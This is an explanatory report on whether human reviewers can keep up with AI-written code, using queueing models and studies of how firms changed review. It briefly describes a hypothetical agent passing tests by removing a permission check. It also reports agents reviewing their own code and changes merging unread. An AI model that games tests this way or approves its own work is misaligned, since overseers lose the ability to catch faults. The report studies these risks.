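# Human review capacity for machine-generated code, models and research output

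## What a human review is and what it is for

In a human review, someone who did not make a piece of technical work examines it before other people rely on it. In software this is mostly code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. AI laboratories do something comparable before they release a model, and journals do it before they publish a paper. For a long time, the work took longer to write than to review. AI systems now write most of the new code at some companies and have begun to run experiments and draft research, while people still do much of the reviewing. This has become a practical problem for anyone who depends on the results, because reviewers may be unable to keep up and may let errors through.

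### One change, from request to merge

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company has handed AI development over to its own Claude models. Its example of a beginner's task is fixing a broken export button. Suppose an engineer gives that task to a coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files and run programs without a person typing the commands.

The agent searches the codebase (the team's shared source code), finds the function behind the button and rewrites a few lines. Then it runs the tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are one way to write a specification, a statement of what an artifact must do that people or machines can check it against. Tests are nearly always incomplete specifications. If nobody wrote a test for exporting an empty table, the agent's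 fix can crash on empty tables and still pass.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main codebase. (Some companies call this a diff or a merge request.) The reviewer sees a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Because an agent wrote the change, it is an agent-authored change even if the engineer submits it from her own account. Anthropic also runs an automated reviewer on proposed changes before they can be merged. An automated reviewer is an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects a change.

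*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine for human review. The author of a change, or a tool, picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author revises, and the exchange continues until the reviewers accept the change or someone abandons it. Google, by its own account, asks for three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language accepts its style. One person often gives all three, and an author with the right standing can give the owner's and style approvals herself. A fault that everyone missed before the merge is called an escaped defect, and users may run into it the next day or never.

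Agents make it less obvious who counts as a reviewer. Independent review means review by someone who neither wrote the change nor instructed the agent that wrote it. An engineer who asks an agent for a fix will probably look at the result, and her reading is worth having, but it is closer to an author checking her own work. Because she knows what she meant by the request, she is badly placed to notice if it was muddled.

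### From inspection meetings to a quick read

Review used to involve much more procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a process that IBM had been applying to large systems. An inspection team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them talked the others through it, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. When someone found an error, the moderator recorded its type and severity and the team moved on without looking for a solution, because Fagan thought a team worked best with a single objective. He limited sessions to two hours, with no more than two a day, because he had noticed that teams found fewer errors after about two hours. Afterwards the author fixed all the errors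 and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes had changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan's code inspections were slow. His planning rates for systems code were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At those rates, a team of four needs about 59 person-hours to inspect a thousand lines, not counting the time to fix any defects.

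It also seems to have worked. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing then found eight more per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Fagan put the efficiency of the inspections at 82 percent. This is an early estimate of a detection rate, the share of defects present in an examined artifact that the reviewer finds. Because nobody knew how many defects were present, Fagan could only divide by the errors eventually found, and the figure comes from one modest program. It is still a useful indication of what prepared people can do when they read slowly and have no other task during the inspection.

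Few organisations kept up traditional inspections, because getting four people into a room takes a lot of time. An older study cited in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that scheduling alone wasted a fifth of the time an inspection took. Inspections were replaced by lighter, informal reviews, which are done through a web tool whenever it suits the reviewer. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined these reviews at Google, using the logs of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. The median review was over in less than four hours from start to finish, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

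Most of those changes received a silent approval, meaning that a human approved them without writing a comment. In the Google logs, this was normal well before coding agents existed. A silent approval can be careful, since many changes are two-line edits to a configuration file that a competent reader can check properly and have nothing to add. Google also ran automated tests and more than a hundred program analysers over the code, which spared reviewers some of the routine checking. But the arrangement depended heavily on changes being small. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the number of useful comments fell as changes grew, and Google strongly encouraged its developers to split up their work for that reason.

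### What reviewers are trying to do

Fagan's inspectors looked only for errors. Lightweight review has since gained other purposes, which matter here because a machine may be able to take over one of them without helping with the rest.

Finding defects is still the top reason people give for reviewing code. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 developers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft, 44 percent of each group ranked it first. They also sorted 570 comments from real reviews and found that only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer naming or removing dead code. These figures don't show what share of defects reviewers catch, because nobody counted the ones they missed, and one comment about a security hole can matter more than many about naming. Bacchelli and Bird's explanation for the mismatch is that reviewers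 often don't understand the change well enough. Developers told them that the hardest part of a review was understanding why the change was made, and rated finding defects as the purpose that required the most understanding.

Reviewers also judge whether a change solves the right problem in a way that fits the rest of the system. Tests are weak here because they check only what somebody thought to test. Suppose the export button had stopped working because of a permission check, and the agent fixed it by removing the check. Every test might pass, but a colleague who remembers that only administrators are supposed to export customer data would reject the change. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered the questions on reviewing, 71 percent felt their reviewing had shifted towards such higher-level concerns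 since AI-assisted writing arrived, while 14 percent disagreed. More than half said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. These are perceptions from one company, but the direction of the shift is clear enough.

Review also spreads knowledge. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the main reason for introducing review there was to force developers to write code that others could understand. It also meant that more than one person would know each piece of the code. Google even says that checking correctness is not the primary benefit it gets from review. It is hard to tell how much of this benefit remains when an agent writes the code. The reviewer can still learn what the new code does, but there may be no junior colleague to learn from the reviewer's comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of respondents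 said that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28 percent disagreed. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that handing all review to machines would start to look inevitable if its only purpose were to find defects, but that teaching and shared ownership make the case for doing so less obvious.

Last, an approval assigns responsibility by putting a second name on the change and leaving a record that engineers can consult years later. Managers at Microsoft liked that nobody could make a change secretly. When an agent writes a change, the approval may be the only time a person takes responsibility for the code, and Houck reports that developers do not want AI to have the final accountability. Companies and researchers disagree sharply about whether people should read every change. The responsibility an approval assigns is easy to fake,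 because rubber-stamping (approving a change without examining it enough to find its faults) leaves the same name in the record as a careful review.

### When the artifact is a model or a paper

A trained model has no readable equivalent of the line-by-line comparison. Training adjusts an enormous number of numbers called weights, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of the old and new values. The nearest equivalent of a pull request is a release candidate, which is one saved version of the model together with the record of its training, its results on evaluations (tests of what the model can do and how it behaves) and a written case for deploying it. Merging corresponds to putting the model into use, either with customers or as a tool for building the next model. People can and should review the training code as usual, but they could approve every line and still not know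 how the model will behave. A team can revert a bad merge fairly easily, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

A submitted manuscript, with its supporting data, code or proofs, is the research equivalent of a pull request, and it is merged when it is accepted into the literature. An earlier, less visible review happens inside the laboratory, when somebody decides whether to believe a result and build the next experiment on it. Anthropic describes a case from April 2026 in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed all the experiments. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. The method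 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A reviewer of that result has to account for 800 hours of agent work and ask whether the rubric measured the right thing.

### How much of the code machines write

The highest figures come from companies that build the models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged to production as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its method for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Google's figure is 75 percent of new code, which Pichai (2026) announced in April in *Cloud Next '26*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that the share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent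 by the autumn of 2025, and that human developers review what the AI generates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still citing the April figure six months later.

Both figures come from companies that counted their own code by their own methods and sell the kind of model that wrote it. Estimates for the wider industry are lower. Fortune (2026) mentions a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub at about 29 percent. EconoTimes considers the industry-wide share unmeasured, but cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that two Harvard researchers, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, found that agents made only 10.8 percent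 of merge requests at more than 700 companies as of March 2026. Some of the gap between 10.8 and 80 percent is real, because the laboratories adopted their own tools early and heavily. Some of it probably comes from measuring different things. If a developer has an agent write code and then submits it herself, the code counts toward AI's share of lines but may not count toward agents' share of merge requests.

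The amount of code matters to a reviewer at least as much as the percentage. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity and not quality. The warning is fair, but reviewers have to read the lines whether they are good or bad, and Anthropic already describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Review load is the number or size of changes that each reviewer must handle in a given period.

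### How much, how carefully and by whom

A company that claims to review all its AI-written code could mean several quite different things.

A claim about human review may refer to review coverage, the share of changes that receive at least one recorded review. Coverage is easy to count from logs, but the number means little unless we know whether the reviewer was a person or a machine.

It is much harder to measure how carefully people read. A common proxy is the share of changes that get a substantive review, meaning a human review with at least one written comment. This measure leaves out thorough reviews that raised no objections and includes reviews that only complained about indentation. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird of reviewers who commented on formatting and missed security problems in the same code. A detection rate would be better evidence, but calculating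 one requires knowing which defects were present, which is rare outside experiments.

The reviewer's identity is also a separate matter. The same approval might come from an independent colleague, the engineer who prompted the agent, an automated reviewer, or the agent that wrote the code.

In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 82 percent said people still check most or all AI-generated code by hand, Inc. Russia reports. But 58 percent said they grasp only the general intent of the code, and another 11 percent mainly check that it runs and passes its tests. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because respondents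 were describing their own workplaces and the survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review. Still, an agent that misread the request while writing the code may well misread it again while checking, and a person who has understood only the code's general intent is unlikely to catch the mistake.

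## Why a queue forms when writing outpaces review

How carefully a person reads a change depends partly on how many others are waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, began with telephone exchanges in the early 1900s and applies fairly directly to pull requests. Even in its simplest model, a modest rise in output can leave a team that coped last year badly behind.

### Arrivals, capacity and waiting

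Suppose a team receives λ changes a day on average (the arrival rate) and can review μ changes a day if there is always one waiting (the review capacity). Utilisation, λ/μ, is the share of its reviewing time that the team needs. *Queuing models* (Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard stability condition that a queue with no limit on its length settles down only when utilisation is below 1.

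Little's law, L = λW, holds for almost any queue. L is the average number of changes in the system (waiting or under review), λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. If 40 pull requests are open on a typical day and 10 arrive daily, the average change takes four days. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, required the process to be in a steady state but assumed almost nothing about the pattern of arrivals, the number of reviewers or the order in which they work. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explained that each item adds waiting time for as long as it is in the queue, so counting the items over time gives the same total as adding up their waits. When the law is applied to review, λ must exclude changes that never join the queue, such as those a team merges without review.

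Little's law can't predict W from λ and μ. For that we need to assume something about randomness, and the usual starting point is the M/M/1 queue. It has a single reviewer, or a team that works like one. Changes arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The queue can grow to any length. If ρ is the utilisation, the chance of finding n changes in the system is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The average number is then ρ/(1 − ρ), and dividing by λ gives

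W = 1/(μ − λ).

If a team can review 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, the average change spends half a day waiting and being reviewed, although the review itself takes only a tenth of a day. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the average change takes two days, so a 19 percent increase in arrivals quadruples the delay. At 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about two changes a day without limit. After 20 working days, about 40 changes are waiting, and a new one has about four days of work ahead of it.

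A queue forms at 8 changes a day, even though the team can handle 10, because a reviewer with a free hour on Tuesday can't save it for Thursday, when six changes arrive at once. If changes arrived at even intervals and took equally long to review, none would wait until arrivals passed 10 a day. In practice both vary, so a manager who wants reviewers to be busy all the time has to accept long waits.

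### Size, bursts and returned work

Review capacity depends on the changes as well as the people. If our team has five hours a day for reviewing and the average change takes 30 minutes, μ is 10 changes a day. If changes get larger and the average rises to 40 minutes, μ falls to 7.5, and a team receiving 8 a day is overloaded even though the number of submissions hasn't increased. One participant in the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manually reviewing an implementation that an AI produced in one shot takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that ratio, a single agent working without a break would occupy three or four full-time reviewers. This is one person's impression, but the problem would remain unless the estimate were much too high.

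Bursts make the wait longer at the same average load. An agent might open a dozen pull requests overnight, and they all reach the reviewers at nine in the morning. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard approximation, due to the mathematician John Kingman, for the average wait before a review starts:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × average review time.

Here cₐ² and cₛ² measure how irregular the arrivals and the review times are. Each is the variance divided by the square of the average, and both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. With 8 changes a day and a capacity of 10, the wait is 0.4 days. If arrivals become burstier and cₐ² rises to 4, the wait grows to one day. The team can still review 10 changes a day on average, so bursts lengthen the queue without changing the arrival rate at which it becomes unstable.

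Irregular review times also lengthen the queue, which is Bartolucci and Vivo's central argument. In their model, people either do a task by hand or check an AI's draft of it. Their example assumes that the manual task takes an hour on average and varies little. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of the time a missed error leads to rework that takes more than two hours on average. The AI route therefore needs only 51 minutes of human attention per task on average. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 33 minutes for the manual route and 42 for the AI route, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Above roughly three tasks every four hours, the AI route has the shorter wait, because the team is so close to its limit that the time saved per task matters more than the irregularity. The inputs are invented, so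 the crossover point can't be applied to a real team, but the example shows that a lower average time per task doesn't guarantee a shorter wait.

Changes that reviewers send back add to the load because they must be reviewed again. If each review has a probability p of ending in a return, the average change needs 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) reviews, so reviews arrive at a rate of λ/(1 − p). If 8 new changes arrive each day and reviewers return one in ten, the team has 8.9 reviews to do each day. The average change then spends a day in the system instead of half a day, not counting the time the author needs to fix it. If reviewers return one in five, the reviews take up the entire capacity of 10. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic because they assume that a second reading takes as long as the first.

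### When arrivals exceed capacity

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) described a growing imbalance between the rate at which agents submit pull requests on GitHub and people's capacity to review them. We can work out what can happen next by writing down how fast the backlog grows:

backlog growth per day = (1 − b)λ − H/t.

Here b is the share of changes that bypass human review, H is the total hours people spend reviewing each day, and t is the human time spent on each review. Returned changes count as arrivals. If growth is positive, waits get longer until one of the four quantities changes. The table uses the team that receives 12 changes a day and has five hours to review them. The last column shows how large each remedy would have to be, on its own, to bring the average time in the system back to half a day.

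| Outcome | What changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Longer waits | Nothing, so the backlog keeps growing | Two more open changes every day |
| Less time per change | t falls | From 30 minutes to about 21 |
| Changes bypass people | b rises | A third of changes go in without human review |
| More reviewers | H rises | From five hours a day to seven |
| Less submitted work | λ falls | From 12 changes a day to 8 |

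Real teams will mix these five outcomes. An automated reviewer relieves the queue either by shortening each human review or by letting some changes skip human review, so it isn't a sixth outcome.

Waits probably can't keep growing for long, since authors eventually give up on changes or the team limits how many can be open. A limit makes any queue stable, but only by turning work away. If the example team allows 20 open changes at a time, it will refuse about 17 percent of submissions and admit just under 10 a day, according to the finite-queue formula in Wu's notes.

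Reviewers can end up reading less without anyone deciding that they should. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each draft, guesses the probability that it contains an error, and reads it properly only if that probability exceeds θ/(κK). K is the harm from an error that escapes, κ is how quickly reading reduces the risk, and θ is the harm from keeping everyone else waiting. As the queue gets longer, θ rises, and the reviewer passes more drafts unread and spends less time on the rest, even though the model includes no fatigue or laziness. In one illustration, the drafts became riskier on average and needed more careful reading, which lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from 11 percent to 33 percent. At that threshold, it would be sensible for the reviewer to pass, unread, a draft with a 30 percent chance of containing an error.

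*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that when agents write code and humans must approve it, the queue grows until review becomes a formality, so agents should take over reviewing too. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) agrees that requiring a human to read every line limits output to human review capacity. But it asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it, and it favors matching the amount of checking to the risk. The arithmetic supports their shared premise that human review limits output, but it can't settle whether agents should take over reviewing, because it doesn't measure the harm done by unread changes. A company could also hire more reviewers or submit less code.

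### How much faster writing speeds up delivery

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If writing takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. As an example, assume that a change takes ten working days from request to release. Assume that writing it takes three of them, and that everything else (deciding what to build, review, testing, release) takes seven and stays the same. These figures are made up for the example. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the change takes 7.3 days, which is a speed-up of 1.37. If the writing becomes instantaneous it takes seven days, a speed-up of 1.43, and no better agent can improve on that.

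A longer review queue can cancel even this gain. Suppose the seven days include half a day in review, as for the team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 8. If easier writing raises submissions to 9.7 a day, the time in review rises to 3.3 days and the total is back above ten days. The team delivers 21 percent more changes, which may well be worth having, but each one takes as long as it did before the team used the agent. Once submissions pass 10 a day, the team can't deliver any more changes without changing how it reviews.

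Reports from practice fit this pattern, although they don't prove that review is the cause. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), written from inside a large organisation, describes an Amdahl effect in which even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity gives only modest gains over the whole development process. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites telemetry in which merged pull requests nearly doubled while organisations' delivery metrics stayed flat. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, notes that the chip-design software company Synopsys reported a speed-up of up to 50 times in one selected hardware workflow, but that this doesn't show an equivalent reduction in the time to deliver a chip. Wang would measure the time to an accepted change instead, and also warns that the number of accepted changes can fall when agents generate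 more variants than engineers and tools can inspect. A simple queue would only put a ceiling on that number, but it would fall if reviewers spent their hours on candidates they end up rejecting.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which is a well-known weakness. Teams with faster tools often attempt more, or take on work they would previously have dropped, and the speed-up of a single change doesn't include the value of that extra work. The stages can also overlap, and AI may speed up some of the work in the other seven days.

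### Where the model is wrong

Little's law holds despite most of the objections to the queueing model, but the formula for W does not, so its numbers are best read as a guide to direction and rough size.

The simple model treats reviewing hours as fixed, but reviewers also write code, and an engineer who hands her own writing to an agent has more time to review. Bartolucci and Vivo's model allows for this because writing, checking and rework all draw on the same people's time. In their illustrative example, 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, which overloads a team working by hand, but the team can keep up if it sends at least 61 percent of tasks through the AI. This works only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand, which is much harder to achieve than producing a quick draft. The benefit is also lost if engineers use the time they save to request more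 code.

Changes also differ in difficulty, and not everyone can review everything. Imagine two reviewers who can each handle 5 changes a day, with 8 arriving daily. If either can take any change, the average time from arrival to completed review is a little over half a day. Suppose instead that 4.8 of the 8 changes touch security code that only one reviewer understands, and the other reviewer takes the rest. The security changes then take five days on average, while the others take about half a day. The team's utilisation is 80 percent in both cases, so a manager looking only at the total would not see the problem. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly suggest measuring the capacity of the scarce reviewing layer, often the senior engineers, rather than headcount.

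The queue affects μ, and ignoring this is perhaps the most serious error. Reviewers facing a long backlog work late or read faster, and reading faster affects how many defects they find. Authors may also hold back small changes or bundle several into one large one, which lowers λ and raises t. The queue can therefore look healthy even when review is poor. If submissions double and the average wait stays at half a day, the team may have hired more reviewers, or each change may be getting half the attention it used to get. We can't tell which from the waiting time alone.

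## How review load and waiting time changed in practice

Several studies now record who reviewed each change, how long it waited and whether the reviewer wrote anything, which is enough to distinguish between the queueing model's outcomes. Their results differ on how teams responded to the extra code. At one closely studied company, people examined a shrinking share of it, while across several hundred others, they put more labour into review and sent more changes back.

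### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit the use of commercial coding tools. Its records covered 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

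The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

A doubling doesn't tell us how much AI contributed, because everyone was under pressure to merge more. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting a tool, while those colleagues' output rises by 10 percent. The method credits AI with a rise of 1.3/1.1, or about 18 percent. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is staggered when people adopt at different times, as they did here. In its simplest form the preferred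 model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + company-wide level that month + β × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0).

The estimate of β was 0.20, an average gain in output of about 22 percent. The gain grew with use, from about 12 percent on adoption to 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. All of these estimates assume that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Output was flat before adoption, which supports the assumption, but developers chose when to start.

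Reviewers were getting more changes, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes and new features grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers therefore don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### Where the extra load went

The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The make-up of review also changed over the study period.

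| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |

These are shares of a fast-growing total, so they understate the increase in code merged without human review. If 11 percent of changes had no human review at first and 32 percent of 3.1 times as many had none at the end, the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The number of substantive reviews grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had capacity for a fixed amount of careful review and to have approved the rest without comment, though some of those silent approvals were surely careful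 too.

The company added some reviewers, probably spent less time on each change and let many more changes merge without human review. Late in the period, it also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Changes that received a substantive review still took longer to merge than before. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of cycle time, the time within which nine in ten changes went from first commit to merge. For all merged changes, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through the slower substantive review, so a manager watching only that figure could easily have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

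He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes waited about 15 percent longer for their first human review and took about 20 percent longer to go from that review to merge or closure. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests that reviewers had more questions about them without finding more that needed revising, although AI-labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. They were just as likely as other changes to get a human review, so the decline in coverage seems to have affected code by people and agents alike, as we would expect if both wait for the same reviewers.

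The load and coverage figures come from one company's history, without a comparison group. The company might have automated some of its review even if its developers had written no more code. The company is also an unusually enthusiastic adopter, and He and colleagues treat their throughput estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

### What a flat revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-labelled change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely, by about the same amount, to open a new feature there. Engineers were therefore more active overall after these merges, with no noticeable shift towards repairs.

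This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. If an agent removes the permission check from an export button, the fault may go unnoticed until the wrong person exports the data. Engineers also often repair a fault with a new change, especially once other code depends on the old one. Agents make such repairs easier, so the revert rate could fall even if the number of defects stayed the same.

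Measuring reverts as a share of all changes can also hide a rise in the number of failures. A company with 20 reverts among 1,000 changes has a revert rate of 2 percent. If it later has 50 among 3,000, the rate has fallen to 1.7 percent, but the number of failures has more than doubled. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their old level at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

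The test of follow-up fixes counts only those made by the original author within at most 14 days, so it would miss a repair by a colleague or one made a month later. Neither measure captures outages or code that works but has become harder to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge these limits and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Slower review across 655 firms

Chen and Stratton, the Harvard researchers, have studied many more companies in less detail. Their data come from Jellyfish, an analytics platform that engineering organisations use to monitor their work. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the 14 November version of their working paper covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Chen and Stratton also use a difference-in-differences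 design, but for whole firms. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they dated each firm's adoption by combining direct measures of AI use with the firm's activity on GitHub.

Press reports in October, including Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), described an earlier version that used data up to March. The newer estimates are larger, with the biggest change in completed work.

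| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed work | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

Completed work here means resolved issues, which are tasks that teams mark as finished in tracking software such as Jira. Jellyfish reported that a still earlier draft, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, had found no significant increase in features shipped. The claim that AI produces more code but no more finished work therefore seems weaker than the October headlines suggested. The later rise may be due to better agents, more practice with them or the different sample.

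Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer. By Little's law, if a firm receives 35.7 percent more pull requests and each stays open 56.1 percent longer, it has about 2.1 times as many open at once.

Firms also shifted people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. After reading their paper, Woodruff concluded that the typical firm responds to a flood of code by putting more effort into reviewing it. He withdrew the claim, which he had made only days earlier, that most teams rubber-stamp the code.

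That may go slightly too far. Review labour rose by 43.4 percent and lines of code by 44 percent, so the labour per line barely changed. The longer review times needn't mean more reading either, if they include hours when the reviewer is busy with something else or the author is making corrections. The comments are also ambiguous. In the data to March, AI agents wrote 23 percent of review comments, according to Infobae. If the 35 percent rise counts those comments, and agents wrote none before adoption, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4 percent. (Infobae also seems to read the 10.8 percent of merge requests that UA.News credits to agents as the share they helped review, so that number is a shaky guide to how much code agents submit.)

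The strongest sign that reviewers were demanding is that the share of pull requests they returned for corrections almost doubled in the data to March. Either stricter reviewers or worse code would raise that share, and both may well have occurred. Either way, human reviewers seem to have put in about as much effort per line as before, which those at the company in He and colleagues' study probably did not.

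Returned changes partly explain why waits grew even if review labour kept pace with the code, since each one joins the queue again. The need for expertise is probably another reason. Chen and Stratton found that someone already familiar with the code carried out 82.8 percent of reviews. Moving an engineer from coding to review does little to shorten a queue of changes to a system she has never worked on. Woodruff argues for this reason that firms can't clear the bottleneck simply by hiring. He is right about the short run, although new reviewers do learn the code over time.

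Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. But bug reports miss many of the same problems that reverts do, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

### Why one company skipped reviews and others slowed down

The difference in volume is probably the main reason. A firm with 36 percent more pull requests can cope by moving some people to review and accepting longer waits. The company in He and colleagues' study had more than three times as many pull requests as before. To maintain the same human coverage and effort per change, it would have needed to triple its reviewing hours while its engineers were trying to double their output.

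The target must have mattered too. When a company judges itself by merged pull requests, a change waiting for careful review lowers its score, and a change merged unread counts as much as one reviewed well. We don't know how many of the firms Chen and Stratton studied had similar targets. Their estimates are averages, so some of the 655 firms may have cut back on review while others became stricter.

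The two patterns could be stages of the same process. Cycle times at He and colleagues' company rose through most of 2025, much as they did at the firms in the Jellyfish data, and fell only as more changes began to skip human review. One company is too few to establish a sequence, but companies have an obvious incentive to follow it. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years under two assumptions. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Simulations that far ahead deserve little trust as forecasts, but a manager who believed them would have a strong reason to speed up review, and the easiest way to do that is to have people stop reading some of the code.

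### Figures from companies that sell tools

Vendors have published more dramatic numbers, some of which seem to conflict. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another analytics company. As teams moved from low to high AI adoption, the median review duration rose by 441.5 percent, while the average roughly doubled. Both figures can be true if quick reviews slowed down the most, but in that case "five times slower" exaggerates the total delay.

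Faros also reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7 percent. This is potentially important because He and colleagues and Chen and Stratton could not measure incidents. However, teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from other teams in many ways, or may have changed in other ways at the same time, and Faros sells a product for managing the problem it describes. The figure is a good reason to collect incident data independently, but I would not use it to estimate the size of the effect.

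Jellyfish has reported both shorter and longer cycle times with AI use. Working with OpenAI, it found that median cycle time was 16.7 hours at companies with no AI use and 12.7 hours at those with full use. This is a correlation across weekly snapshots of companies, and cycle time can fall when coding gets faster even if review gets slower. Jellyfish also reported that its own engineering team more than doubled its output after adopting an automated reviewer, but that cycle times rose, which it attributed to competition for human reviewers. That explanation fits the queueing model well, but the post was also promoting AI code review.

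### Meta's backlog and the burden on experienced developers

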